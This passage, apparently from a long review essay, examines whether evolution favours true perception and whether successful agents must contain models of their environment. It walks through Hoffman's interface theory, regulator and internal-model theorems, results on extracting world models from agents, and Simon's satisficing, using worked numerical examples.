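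How often the two strategies make the same choice depends on the world and can't be determined by counting percepts. If each percept covers 100 equally probable states with unrelated payoffs, the payoff of any one state has a correlation of only 0.1 with the average payoff, and the two strategies will choose almost independently. If each percept nearly always has the same cause, they will nearly always agree.

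The 2021 abstract still states that Fitness-only's dominance increases with the number of percepts. In a given world, though, adding percepts makes each one cover fewer states. If neighbouring states have similar payoffs, the average payoff over a percept approaches the payoff of its most probable state. The two strategies may still differ, but the payoff Truth loses as a result shrinks. The theorem is about how often Fitness-only comes out ahead, regardless of the margin.

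### What would make a percept false

Berke and colleagues note that several critics, including the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, objected to the way Hoffman's group describes veridical perception. One form of this objection is that nobody can say whether a percept is true without knowing what it means. In a comment on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, a reader complained that the simulations never specify what any percept is about. The frog sees both very fresh and very salty water as red. If red means "low salinity", the frog is often wrong, but if it means "bad for eggs", the frog's percepts are always accurate about something that matters to it.

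*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), a later defence of the interface theory, replies that the proofs don't assume that percepts have meanings. It adds that an error-correcting code can detect a garbled message without anyone knowing what the message means. For example, if every message must contain an even number of ones, a message with three ones has an error.

This reply works for one kind of accuracy. One can test whether percepts preserve the order of salinities without deciding what red means, just as one can use a code to check whether a pattern has survived copying. The reply doesn't help with the truth of beliefs, which depends on what they mean. Even the code works only because the sender and receiver have agreed which patterns to allow.

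*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* also defends giving every possible payoff function the same weight. It proves that, under this weighting, functions that preserve the structure of the world have a probability of zero. Such functions are rare even in a small example. If 11 quantities have 11 different payoffs, the payoffs rise steadily or fall steadily in only two of the 39,916,800 ways to match them up. Critics object that payoffs in nature don't arise at random in this way. The paper answers that equal weights are the standard unbiased choice, and that anyone who prefers other weights would have to explain why the logic of natural selection requires them.

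Payoffs that jump wildly from one salinity to the next should be much rarer than smooth ones, because water with 3.1 percent salt has nearly the same chemical effect on an egg as water with 3.0 percent. A smooth payoff can still peak at a middle salinity, as the frog's does, so this doesn't refute the claim about single payoff functions. Smoothness becomes important when the frog uses the same percepts for many purposes.

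### Too much or too little

According to Dalla Riva, the vision scientist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that Hoffman's group had considered only how species adapt over evolutionary time, and had ignored how an animal keeps its own body in balance from hour to hour. Too much water is bad for an animal, and so is too little. If both produce the same percept, the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to drink. Anderson therefore concluded that percepts have to rise and fall with the amount of the resource.

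Hoffman and his colleagues replied that they knew of no evidence that payoffs shape learning within a lifetime less than they shape evolution, and that the idea seemed implausible. They may be right, but that wouldn't solve the thirsty animal's problem. Suppose water levels run from 1 to 11, the best level is 6, and drinking raises the level by 3. Levels 2 and 10 are equally bad, but drinking at level 2 brings the animal to 5, which is nearly ideal, while drinking at level 10 makes things worse.

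An interface theorist could answer that percepts should track the payoff of drinking rather than the payoff of having a certain amount of water. A percept tuned to drinking would distinguish level 2 from level 10. But the animal's other actions, such as resting in the shade or looking for salt, have their own payoffs, and a percept that suits one action may be wrong for another. Anderson's objection therefore becomes a question about animals with several payoff functions.

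Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had considered this question in 2012. They saw "no principled reason why" perception that serves more purposes should become truer, but left the matter open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues found only two papers in the later debate that took it up, and both approached it differently. They were a 2019 paper by Manolo Martínez and *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* by Adriano Angelucci and colleagues. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that in a changing environment an animal gains fitness, up to a point, by picking up information that seems useless at the time, because it may need that information after the weather or its food supply changes. They suggest that this advantage holds even over a rival whose perception uses the same number of bits.

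### Many goals, one perceptual system

Berke and colleagues gave their frog a second need. It eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. The percepts that were ideal for laying eggs now make it harder to find food, because the frog sees fresh and very salty pools as the same colour. Percepts that pick out only the freshest pools would help it find food but not a place for its eggs. People have far more purposes than the frog does. Someone looking at a tree branch may want a weapon, a walking stick or firewood.

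To find out what natural selection would do, the researchers used nearly the same simulation as Hoffman's group. The world contained 11 amounts of a resource, and each agent had a fixed rule that assigned one of two colours to each amount. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faced between 2 and 11 different amounts. It knew the payoff function for that round, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose an amount of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their parent's rule with occasional mutations. A population of 1,000 agents evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions.

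A rule counted as veridical if all the amounts it assigned to one colour were smaller than all those it assigned to the other. With one payoff function, a veridical rule was the most common at the end of only 8 percent of the simulations. The figure rose to 12 percent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. Only about 1 percent of the possible rules are veridical, and most mutations lead away from them. The researchers also left out payoffs that rise or fall steadily, which would have favoured veridical rules from the start.

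Perception may become veridical even in animals with few goals, if those goals differ enough. The large numbers came from simulations with random payoff functions, many of which were alike. When the researchers used just two functions and controlled how much they overlapped, a veridical rule won in all the simulations at the lowest overlap, about 10 percent, and in 91 percent of the simulations when the overlap was about half. When the two functions were almost identical, it won in only 10 percent of the simulations.

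"Veridical" means very little here, however. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 percent of the agents ended up with a rule that divides the amounts almost evenly, with the five or six smallest in one colour and the rest in the other. Such an agent can tell a small amount from a large one but not 7 from 11. Its perception preserves order, at the lowest possible resolution, but not distance or proportion. The simulations support the claim that selection for many purposes favours percepts that group similar amounts together, which is more modest than Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people see the world as it is.

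The result also depends on payoffs changing smoothly with amount. In every task, neighbouring amounts had similar payoffs, so an agent usually did best by giving them the same colour. Berke and colleagues point out that if payoffs jumped erratically from one amount to the next, no grouping would be better than any other across many tasks. They think this limit is reasonable, since an agent would have little reason to perceive a quantity whose size was unrelated to its effects.

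Berke and colleagues also assume that perception stays the same when the goal changes. If the frog's eyes could switch to one set of colours for laying eggs and another for hunting, it could have a separate interface for each purpose. They think human perception doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Other psychologists report that goals and burdens do change what people see, for instance that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper. The dispute is unresolved, so Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on perception being fixed.

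They also allow for animals that can perceive more dimensions than they have tasks. Each dimension could then specialise in one task and work as an interface for it. A dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung, in which case Hoffman's theory might describe the beetle well.

### Which distinctions perception has to keep

The simulations show a trend but don't explain exactly which differences an animal needs to perceive. Dalla Riva sets out to answer this with a theory of agents that use one fixed perceptual system for every task. The theory starts by measuring how far apart two states of the world are for the agent's purposes. If f(w) is the payoff of state w in task f, the squared task distance between two states is

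σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))².

Common tasks count for more in the average than rare ones. The tasks separate two states if the distance between them is above zero, meaning at least some tasks give the states different payoffs. If the distance is zero, the difference between the states never affects the payoff.

Suppose a frog lives among four equally common kinds of pool and spends equal time on its two tasks.

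| Pool | Laying eggs | Finding food |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly salty | 1 | 1 |
| Salty | 1 | 0 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

Fresh and slightly salty pools differ only for eggs, so their squared distance is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. Fresh and salty pools differ for both tasks, so their squared distance is 1. Every pair of pools differs for at least one task, so the tasks separate all four pools.

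Now suppose the frog has to estimate a pool's payoff from its percept. If several kinds of pool produce the same percept, its best estimate is their average payoff. Dalla Riva measures the frog's performance by its risk, the average squared error of these estimates across all tasks. The risk works out as a sum over every pair of states that share a percept:

risk = sum of π(w₁) × π(w₂) × σ²(w₁, w₂) / π(C),

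where π(w) is the probability of a state and π(C) is the total probability of all the states that produce that percept.

None of the terms in this sum can be negative, so the risk is zero only if every merged pair has a task distance of zero, which is the condition for ecological veridicality. To meet it, the agent needs at least one percept for each group of states that its tasks treat alike. A frog that only laid eggs would need two percepts, one for the middle pools and one for the fresh and very salty ones. These two percepts are Hoffman's interface, which has zero risk in this case. If the frog also had to find food, it would need four.

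The frog doesn't need more than that. If some of the fresh pools had pink stones and others had grey ones, and the colour affected neither eggs nor food, the frog could safely merge them. It could also safely keep them apart, since the theorem includes no penalty for extra percepts. In a real frog, extra percepts would need receptors and nerve cells, so selection would presumably favour merging the two.

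Adding tasks never reduces the number of groups, because two states that one task separates stay separate whatever tasks are added later. Diverse goals therefore push perception towards greater resolution. But even a single task can require an agent to distinguish every state, because if payoffs vary continuously and at random, each state will almost certainly have a different payoff. The frog could safely merge some of the 11 salinities only because her payoff curve was symmetrical. The curve had six different values, so she needed six percepts to estimate every payoff correctly, whereas a slightly lopsided curve would have required 11.

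### When there are too few percepts

If an animal has fewer percepts than its tasks require, it has to merge some states that matter. Dalla Riva shows that its best option is the grouping with the lowest total risk. The frog with four pools and two percepts could group the pools in several ways.

| Grouping | Risk, tasks equally common | Risk if 70% of its tasks are finding food |
|---|---|---|
| The two fresher pools, the two saltier pools | 0.125 | 0.075 |
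| The two middle pools, the two extreme pools | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Fresh pools, all the others | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Fresh and salty pools, slightly salty and very salty pools | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first grouping keeps the order of salinity, and the second is the interface for eggs. They do equally well if the frog's two tasks are equally common. The first does better if the frog spends more time looking for food, and the second does better if it spends more time on eggs. So a second task doesn't guarantee that perception will preserve even the order of amounts. With two percepts and thousands of varied tasks, as in the simulations of Berke and colleagues, percepts that preserve order usually do better because most tasks give neighbouring amounts similar payoffs.

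The same calculation predicts that animals will use their limited percepts where most of their needs are. Dalla Riva tested this in simulations that made the tasks in one region of the world increasingly important. The evolved agents tended to use more percepts for that region, but the effect was small and the error bars mostly overlapped.

Dalla Riva also calculates how many tasks an animal would have to meet before every kind of harmful merging had shown up as an error. For the four pools, the formula shows that about 4,400 tasks are enough for 95 percent confidence. The frog needs only six, because by then there is only a 3 percent chance that it has met the same task every time. Dalla Riva acknowledges that the formula assumes the worst case and should not be used to estimate the number for real animals.

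Squared error is also a stricter standard than regret, since a wrong estimate does no harm unless it changes the choice. If one pool yields 7 units of food and another yields 8, a frog that can't tell them apart has an expected squared error above zero. But if it only ever has to choose between one of these pools and a pond that yields 4, it can pick the pool every time and have no regret. To act well, an animal only needs to distinguish states that have different best actions, which may require far fewer distinctions than ecological veridicality does.

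If perception could change with the goal, the frog with four pools would need only two percepts. It could see the middle pools as green when looking for a place to lay eggs, and the fresher pools as green when hungry. But a pool's colors under the two goals would together identify it, so something in the frog would still have to respond differently to all four pools, unless the sense organ itself changed. Flexible perception would only move the accurate part of the model to an earlier stage.

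Ecological veridicality also doesn't require percepts to resemble anything. Since the names of percepts are arbitrary, a frog could do perfectly well with "good for both", "good for eggs", "good for food" and "good for neither". Hoffman could fairly call this an interface, since it describes the pools only by their worth to the frog and doesn't show that they form a scale from fresh to salty. Yet if all four kinds of pool were equally common, the frog's percepts would carry two bits of information about the kind of pool it was looking at, as much as a perfect salinity meter would.

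## Theorems that successful agents must contain a model

A frog that needs both food and a place to lay its eggs must distinguish between pools that a frog with only one of those needs could treat as the same. Since 1970, cyberneticians, engineers and computer scientists have tried to prove the broader claim that any agent that succeeds at its task must contain a model of its environment. Their theorems use different definitions of "success" and "model", and some prove much less than the papers' titles suggest.

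### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby studied regulators, which respond to a changing system to keep some outcome steady. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z. They call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as it can.

Suppose that a greenhouse keeper can heat, do nothing or cool, and that the three kinds of weather in this table are equally common.

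| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | ideal | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | ideal | too cold |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | ideal |

The keeper heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, but tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to heat or do nothing. The greenhouse is ideal on five-sixths of days and too hot on the rest, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the keeper always does nothing on mild days, the entropy falls to zero.

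Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this example:

1. Take a regulator that makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, and suppose that in some state it sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes.
2. Let it give the response that leads to the more common of the two outcomes slightly more often, and the other response less often. This makes the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal, which always lowers entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. All the responses that the regulator gives in any one state must lead to the same outcome.
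3. If it still has several responses for one state, pick one and drop the rest. The outcomes stay the same and the regulator becomes simpler.

The simplest successful regulator therefore gives exactly one response to each state of the system, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model, and that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment.

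### A glass cover over a candle

A function can give the same response to every state. Suppose the wind may blow on a candle from the north, east, south or west, and a glass cover keeps the flame steady in all four cases. A regulator that always leaves the cover on brings the entropy of the outcome to zero and gives exactly one response to each state, so it meets every condition of the theorem. But its response carries no information about the wind's direction. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) says it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model of the system.

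Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. The same article repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C). The temperature hardly varies, so the thermostat is successful by Conant and Ashby's definition, although nobody could live in the room.

Another problem is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to S, the system's state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that must get its information about the system from some input, but then analyse one that has direct access to the system's exact state. A regulator that only copied the state would therefore count as a model without inferring anything.

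Wentworth shows that the theorem still holds if the regulator gets data that determine the state exactly. If the data don't determine the state, he replaces the goal of low entropy with that of high expected payoff. The simplest optimal regulator then responds the same way to any two sets of data that give the same probabilities for the system's states. It acts as if it had calculated those probabilities by Bayes' rule, though it may not have calculated them at all. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also covers regulators with imperfect knowledge, and lets chance affect the outcome even when the state and the response are fixed.

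The original theorem requires a model only in the sense of a fixed rule for responding. The rule can ignore the environment completely, so the theorem sets no minimum for accuracy.

### Remembering before the task is known

Wentworth's main repair is to make the regulator store information before it knows what the information will be for. Suppose a forager looks over a risky patch at dusk and learns from the signs there the probability p that the patch will yield 10 units of food the next day instead of nothing. In the morning it learns what a safe patch will yield, and has to choose between the two using its memory of the risky one.

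If the safe patch always yields 4, the forager needs to remember only whether p is above 0.4, which takes one bit. If the safe patch may yield any whole number of units from 1 to 9, the forager has to remember which tenth of the scale p falls in. If the safe patch may yield any amount between 0 and 10, any two values of p lead to different choices for some possible yield, so a forager that always makes the best choice must remember p exactly.

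Wentworth proves the general version. If the later tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task, an optimal regulator has to store different memories for them. If it also stores as little as possible, it won't keep anything else. For example, if mossy stones and birdsong both mean that p is 0.7, the forager will remember 0.7 and forget which sign it saw. The regulator's memory then corresponds one-to-one with the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states, though it can encode them in any way.

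This theorem does require a model, and one whose probabilities are exactly right given the evidence, because Wentworth assumes perfect choices. If p is 0.70 and the forager remembers 0.68, it will choose wrongly only when the safe patch yields between 6.8 and 7 units. If all yields from 0 to 10 are equally likely, it loses an average of 0.002 units a day, which would hardly affect natural selection.

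The variety of tasks has the same effect here as in ecological veridicality, where an agent must distinguish any states whose difference matters for some task. Wentworth applies the idea to memory instead of perception. An animal that always faces the same choice can manage with one bit, however complicated its surroundings.

### Cancelling a draught

A reader's comment under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that an ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the disturbance. Conant and Ashby regarded this kind of control as inferior because the regulator reacts only after something has gone wrong. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of icy air. The cow senses the cold at its skin and produces extra heat before its blood cools, and its brain temperature even rises.

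Engineers nevertheless use a theorem about regulators that respond to errors. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Francis and Wonham (1976) proved that such a regulator must contain a copy of the process that generates a lasting disturbance to cancel that disturbance completely and keep cancelling it when the equipment changes slightly.

A constant draught is the simplest case. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target of 20 °C. The neighbouring rooms are at 20 °C, so a fifth of any gap closes by itself each hour, while the draught removes 2 degrees an hour and the heater adds u. One hour later the gap is

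0.8x + u − 2.

Suppose the heater responds only to the present error, with u = −0.3x. The room settles 4 degrees too cold, because at exactly 20 °C the heater would be off and the draught would cool the room again. A stronger response, u = −0.8x, leaves it 2 degrees too cold. No rule of this form can hold the room within 1 degree of the target, because the response would have to be so strong that it would overshoot and make the temperature swing back and forth without settling.

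Now suppose the controller has a memory, m. Each hour it subtracts 0.1x from m, so m rises while the room is too cold, and it sets the heater to u = m − 0.3x. m stops changing only when x is zero, and x can stay at zero only if m is 2. So the room settles at exactly 20 °C, with m equal to the strength of the draught. If the draught strengthens to 3 degrees an hour, the room cools at first, then returns to 20 °C as m rises to 3.

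The model in this controller is the rule that m stays the same when there is no error, just as the draught stays the same from hour to hour. To completely cancel a draught that rose and fell every 24 hours, a controller would need an internal 24-hour cycle, and even a 23-hour cycle would never do so.

However, m doesn't have to be correct. If the heater wears out and delivers only 90 percent of what the controller orders, m will settle at 2.22. This overestimates the draught by 11 percent, yet the room is at exactly 20 °C. A controller that measured the draught correctly as 2 and ordered 2 degrees of heat would get only 1.8, and the room would settle at 19 °C.

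The internal model principle thus requires an exact model only of how the disturbance changes over time. The controller doesn't need a model of the room's size or where the draught comes from. The requirement applies only to a controller that has to remove the error entirely, so an animal that can tolerate being a few degrees too cold may not need such a model.

### Bits of knowledge and bits of control

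Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found how much a regulator must know to reduce disorder by a given amount. Let B be the most that any single fixed action can lower the entropy of the system, whatever the starting probabilities. Let I be the mutual information between the system's starting state and the action that the controller takes. Then

entropy before − entropy after ≤ B + I.

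Suppose a storm leaves a lighthouse lamp pointing north, east, south or west with equal probability, so the entropy of its direction is 2 bits. The keeper can turn the lamp by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If the keeper can't see the lamp, the turn can't depend on its direction. Any such turn leaves all four directions equally likely and the entropy at 2 bits, so B is zero.

If the keeper sees the lamp's direction exactly, he can always turn it to north. He uses 2 bits of information and removes 2 bits of entropy. If he knows only which pair the direction belongs to, north and east or south and west, he has 1 bit. He can turn the lamp 180 degrees when it points south or west, so that it always ends up pointing north or east, and 1 bit of entropy remains. No rule can remove more entropy with the same information.

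The proof starts with the occasions when the keeper takes a particular action. On those occasions, the lamp's starting direction has some distribution, and the action can lower that distribution's entropy by at most B. Averaged over all his actions, the entropy of the starting direction given the action is the original entropy minus I. So the final entropy is at least the original entropy minus I minus B.

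If the lamp also has a spring that returns it to north from any direction, the keeper can release the spring without looking. B is then 2 bits, and he needs no information. The spring works like the glass cover over the candle. The Touchette–Lloyd bound requires information only for the part of the regulation that a blind action can't achieve.

The theorem requires a definite number of bits of information about the system's present state. This requirement is weaker than true belief, since mutual information can be high even when beliefs are false, and it is also weaker than an ability to predict. The bound is only an upper limit, so a keeper can know the direction exactly and still turn the lamp at random.

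### Agents that cope with changed conditions

All these regulators work in one fixed environment. An agent that must keep doing well when the environment changes may need to know more, including what causes what.

Suppose a fisher stays in port whenever the barometer is low. The rule works well because low readings usually come before storms. But if the barometer breaks and always reads low, the rule will keep her in port permanently. She can avoid this mistake if she knows that low readings don't cause storms and someone tells her about the fault.

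*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens if someone changes one of them from outside. The theorem covers decisions like the fisher's, which affect her payoff but not the weather.

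Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a trip gains the fisher 3 units in calm weather and loses her 7 in a storm, so she should sail if the probability of a storm is below 30 percent. Now suppose researchers who can cause storms set the barometer to "low" by hand and tell her so. They also tell her that they will cause a storm with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If p is the natural probability of a storm, the total probability is q + (1 − q)p. If she sails when q is below 12.5 percent and stays in port when it is above, the total must be 30 percent when q is 12.5 percent, so p is 20 percent.

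The researchers then set the barometer to "high" and repeat the test. If she switches at the same q, her choices imply that the barometer has no effect on storms. Similar tests of all the variables that affect her payoff would reveal the whole causal model. That model is exactly right if she always makes the best choice and approximately right if her regret is small, with an error that shrinks as the regret does.

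So this theorem implies that the agent needs an accurate model of causes as well as of regularities. It reaches this conclusion by making a strong assumption, that the agent does well under many artificial changes it may never meet in ordinary life. A fisher whose barometer never breaks can do just as well with the simple rule.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The simulation lemma implies that accurate transition probabilities are enough for good long-range planning. Richens and colleagues prove a partial converse: an agent that does well at enough long-range goals must have learned those probabilities.

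The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice among several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ (delta) if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 10 percent and a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time.

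To find out what a robot has learned about a sticking door, for example, researchers can give it this either-or goal:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

They only have to see which button the robot presses first. Suppose the door opens on 30 percent of pushes. When k is 2, the red option has a 38 percent chance of success and the blue one 62 percent. When k is 3, red has 65 percent and blue 35. A perfect robot will press blue first for values of k below 3 and red first from 3 upward. Dividing this switching point by the number of pushes gives the probability that the door opens, 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives all the transition probabilities.

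An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point. If its failure rate can be as high as 40 percent, it may already press red when k is 2, because red's 38 percent chance of success is more than 0.6 times the other option's 62 percent. It can't press red when k is 1, since red would succeed only 15 percent of the time and the other option 85 percent. So the estimate will be either 0.2 or 0.3.

For a true probability p, an estimate p̂ and goals of depth n, the error satisfies

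|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and another for the result. Pressing the button adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The table gives the largest possible error for the door that opens on 30 percent of pushes.

| Pushes | Goal depth | Failure rate up to 10% | Failure rate up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
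| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

Even a robot with a failure rate of 90 percent must have the probability nearly right if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, goals of 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10 percent allow an error of 0.0033, three times the true probability, so the robot could treat the event as impossible. That would be harmless if the event were a door opening, but not if it were a predator attacking a forager.

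The either-or goals are also an odd test. Animals have to weigh risks, but they seldom need an event to happen at most 30 times in 100. Doing well at such goals is close to already knowing the probability, so the theorem is less surprising than its title. Richens and colleagues argue that the tasks are simple either-or navigation problems, and their proof uses only a few of them. They add that other sets of tasks would probably work too.

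The experiments used a simpler choice between two unbroken runs of results. For example, a robot might choose between the door staying shut 20 times in a row and the door opening k times in a row. If it prefers the openings when k is 5 but not when k is 6, the door must open on about 29 percent of pushes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 100, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced.

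The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But all these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned. So the experiments show that researchers can extract a model from an agent that has one, but they don't test whether an agent built without one would acquire one.

The theorem covers any agent, however it works inside. It proves that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although Li and colleagues would say that such a table contains no model, as they say of the table for tic-tac-toe.

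The probabilities recovered from an agent match the world only if the agent actually succeeds in it, and consistent preferences are not enough. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that someone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs can be completely false. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure would also recover false beliefs from an agent that acted competently given those beliefs.

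An agent with many goals needs less causal knowledge than an agent in changing conditions. If the fisher knows how often each combination of barometer reading and weather follows any other, she can plan for any goal while the barometer works. She would need to know whether the day's weather moves the barometer or the reverse only if someone interfered with one of them.

### One-step goals and coin tosses

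The result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they can reach in one step. For example, a robot that must get through either a left or a right door on its next move only needs to know which is more likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the doors open 90 and 80 percent of the time or 30 and 20 percent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent with one-step goals give no information about the size of any transition probability. They consider an environment where every action has the same effect. All actions are then equally good, so whatever the agent does is compatible with every value of the probability. In ordinary environments, its choices do show an order, such as that the left door opens at least as often as the right one, but they don't narrow down how often either door opens. So the theorem doesn't require an agent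 with one-step goals to have a transition model, although the agent still has to rank its actions correctly.

The original proof also assumes that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The two-button example shows the reason for this limit. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue, then goes to the door and pushes, will succeed exactly half the time, since one option or the other must come true. The best possible chance of success is never more than 1, so the robot's failure rate is at most 50 percent, even though it knows nothing about how often the door opens.

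Below that limit, random agents still have to contain a model, though Cifuentes's guarantee is looser. With 100 pushes and a failure rate of up to 10 percent, the largest possible error for the door that opens on 30 percent of pushes is about 0.07 instead of 0.05. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments the agent can't fully observe, and proves a version that requires success at far fewer goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences. As the depth n grows, the error in that version shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

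### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Many simple machines seem to succeed without a model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles that can steer towards a lamp because each of their two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a theorem that covers such machines by redefining what it means to have a model. In their theorem, an observer assigns beliefs to the agent, and the observer's choices determine what they are.

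The observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of those combinations form a safe set, which the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then say that the agent, in a given internal state, believes the environment is in one of the states that the safe set pairs with that internal state.

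Suppose a furnace warms a room by 1 °C an hour when it is on, and the room cools by 1 °C an hour when it is off. A thermostat switches the furnace off when the room reaches 22 °C and on when it falls to 18 °C. The temperature can then stay between 18 and 22 °C forever, with the furnace on at 18 to 21 °C and off at 19 to 22 °C. An observer can therefore say the thermostat believes the room is at 18 to 21 °C when the furnace is on and at 19 to 22 °C when it is off.

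These beliefs change in a reasonable way. If the furnace has been on for an hour and the room hasn't reached 22 °C, the temperature must now be between 19 and 21 °C. The thermostat's belief, 18 to 21 °C, is vaguer but consistent with this. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out anything that its earlier belief and its sensors leave possible. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that the agent updates consistently and that always imply its goal is met.

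As long as the agent and its environment start in the safe set, the beliefs assigned in this way are always true, but they may be nearly useless. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can say that it believes the door is in one of the positions compatible with the doorstop's job, but this belief never changes. At the other extreme, the theorem assigns a detective beliefs that change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and these beliefs reflect real knowledge of the case.

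The theorem therefore requires a true model of the environment, but the model can be as coarse as a single belief that never changes. The model also depends partly on the observer, since another observer could choose a different goal or safe set and assign the same machine different beliefs. Conant and Ashby took their theorem to mean that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from theirs, because a designer can use a doorstop to hold a door open without first building a model.

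## Simple models under limited time, memory and data

The theorems about regulators and general agents cover how well an agent does but leave out the resources needed to build and run its model. A brain that stores accurate probabilities for every state needs food, time to compute and many observations. The argument from survival to true belief also leaves out these demands, since the effort of forming a truer belief may outweigh its benefit to an animal. Even if thinking took no effort, an agent with few observations could predict worse with a more faithful kind of model than with a cruder one.

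### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticised economic theory's "economic man", who knows his options and their possible outcomes, can rank those outcomes, and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in any decision of real complexity. He proposed studying an organism that deliberately simplifies its model of the situation until it can handle the computation. This work began research on bounded rationality.

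One of Simon's simplifications is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory option, a method he later called satisficing. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon tried two such positions, looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

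He also considered someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the owner has to sell within three days. An owner who knows these odds can work backwards from the last day, when she must take whatever comes and averages $15,000. If she reaches the second day, she should therefore refuse only $10,000, and will average $16,667. So on the first day she should hold out for $20,000, which makes her overall average $17,778. An owner with almost no model of the market, who doesn't know the odds and takes the first offer of at least $15,000 or whatever comes on the last day, averages $17,222, about 3 percent less.

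Her rule works because $15,000 is a sensible level for these offers. If she held out for $25,000, she would always take the last offer and would average only $15,000. Simon suggested that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not, so the level comes to fit the surroundings without their having to calculate probabilities.

In a 1956 paper, Simon applied the same idea to an animal searching for food scattered at random. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food and the animal sees 1,000 new points with every move. The chance that it sees no food in 100 moves is about 1 in 22,000. If it can go that long without eating, it will nearly always reach its next meal by wandering until it sees food, so it needs no map. *4.3 Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of this model, shows that when food is rare,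 such an animal does need eyesight and a habit of moving fairly directly.

Many economists accepted that deciding takes time and effort but held that people still maximise utility once these are counted, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon objected that an organism generally doesn't know how much utility it loses by deliberating. To find out whether another hour of thought is worthwhile, it would have to solve a problem that may be harder than the original one.

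### A false model that predicts better

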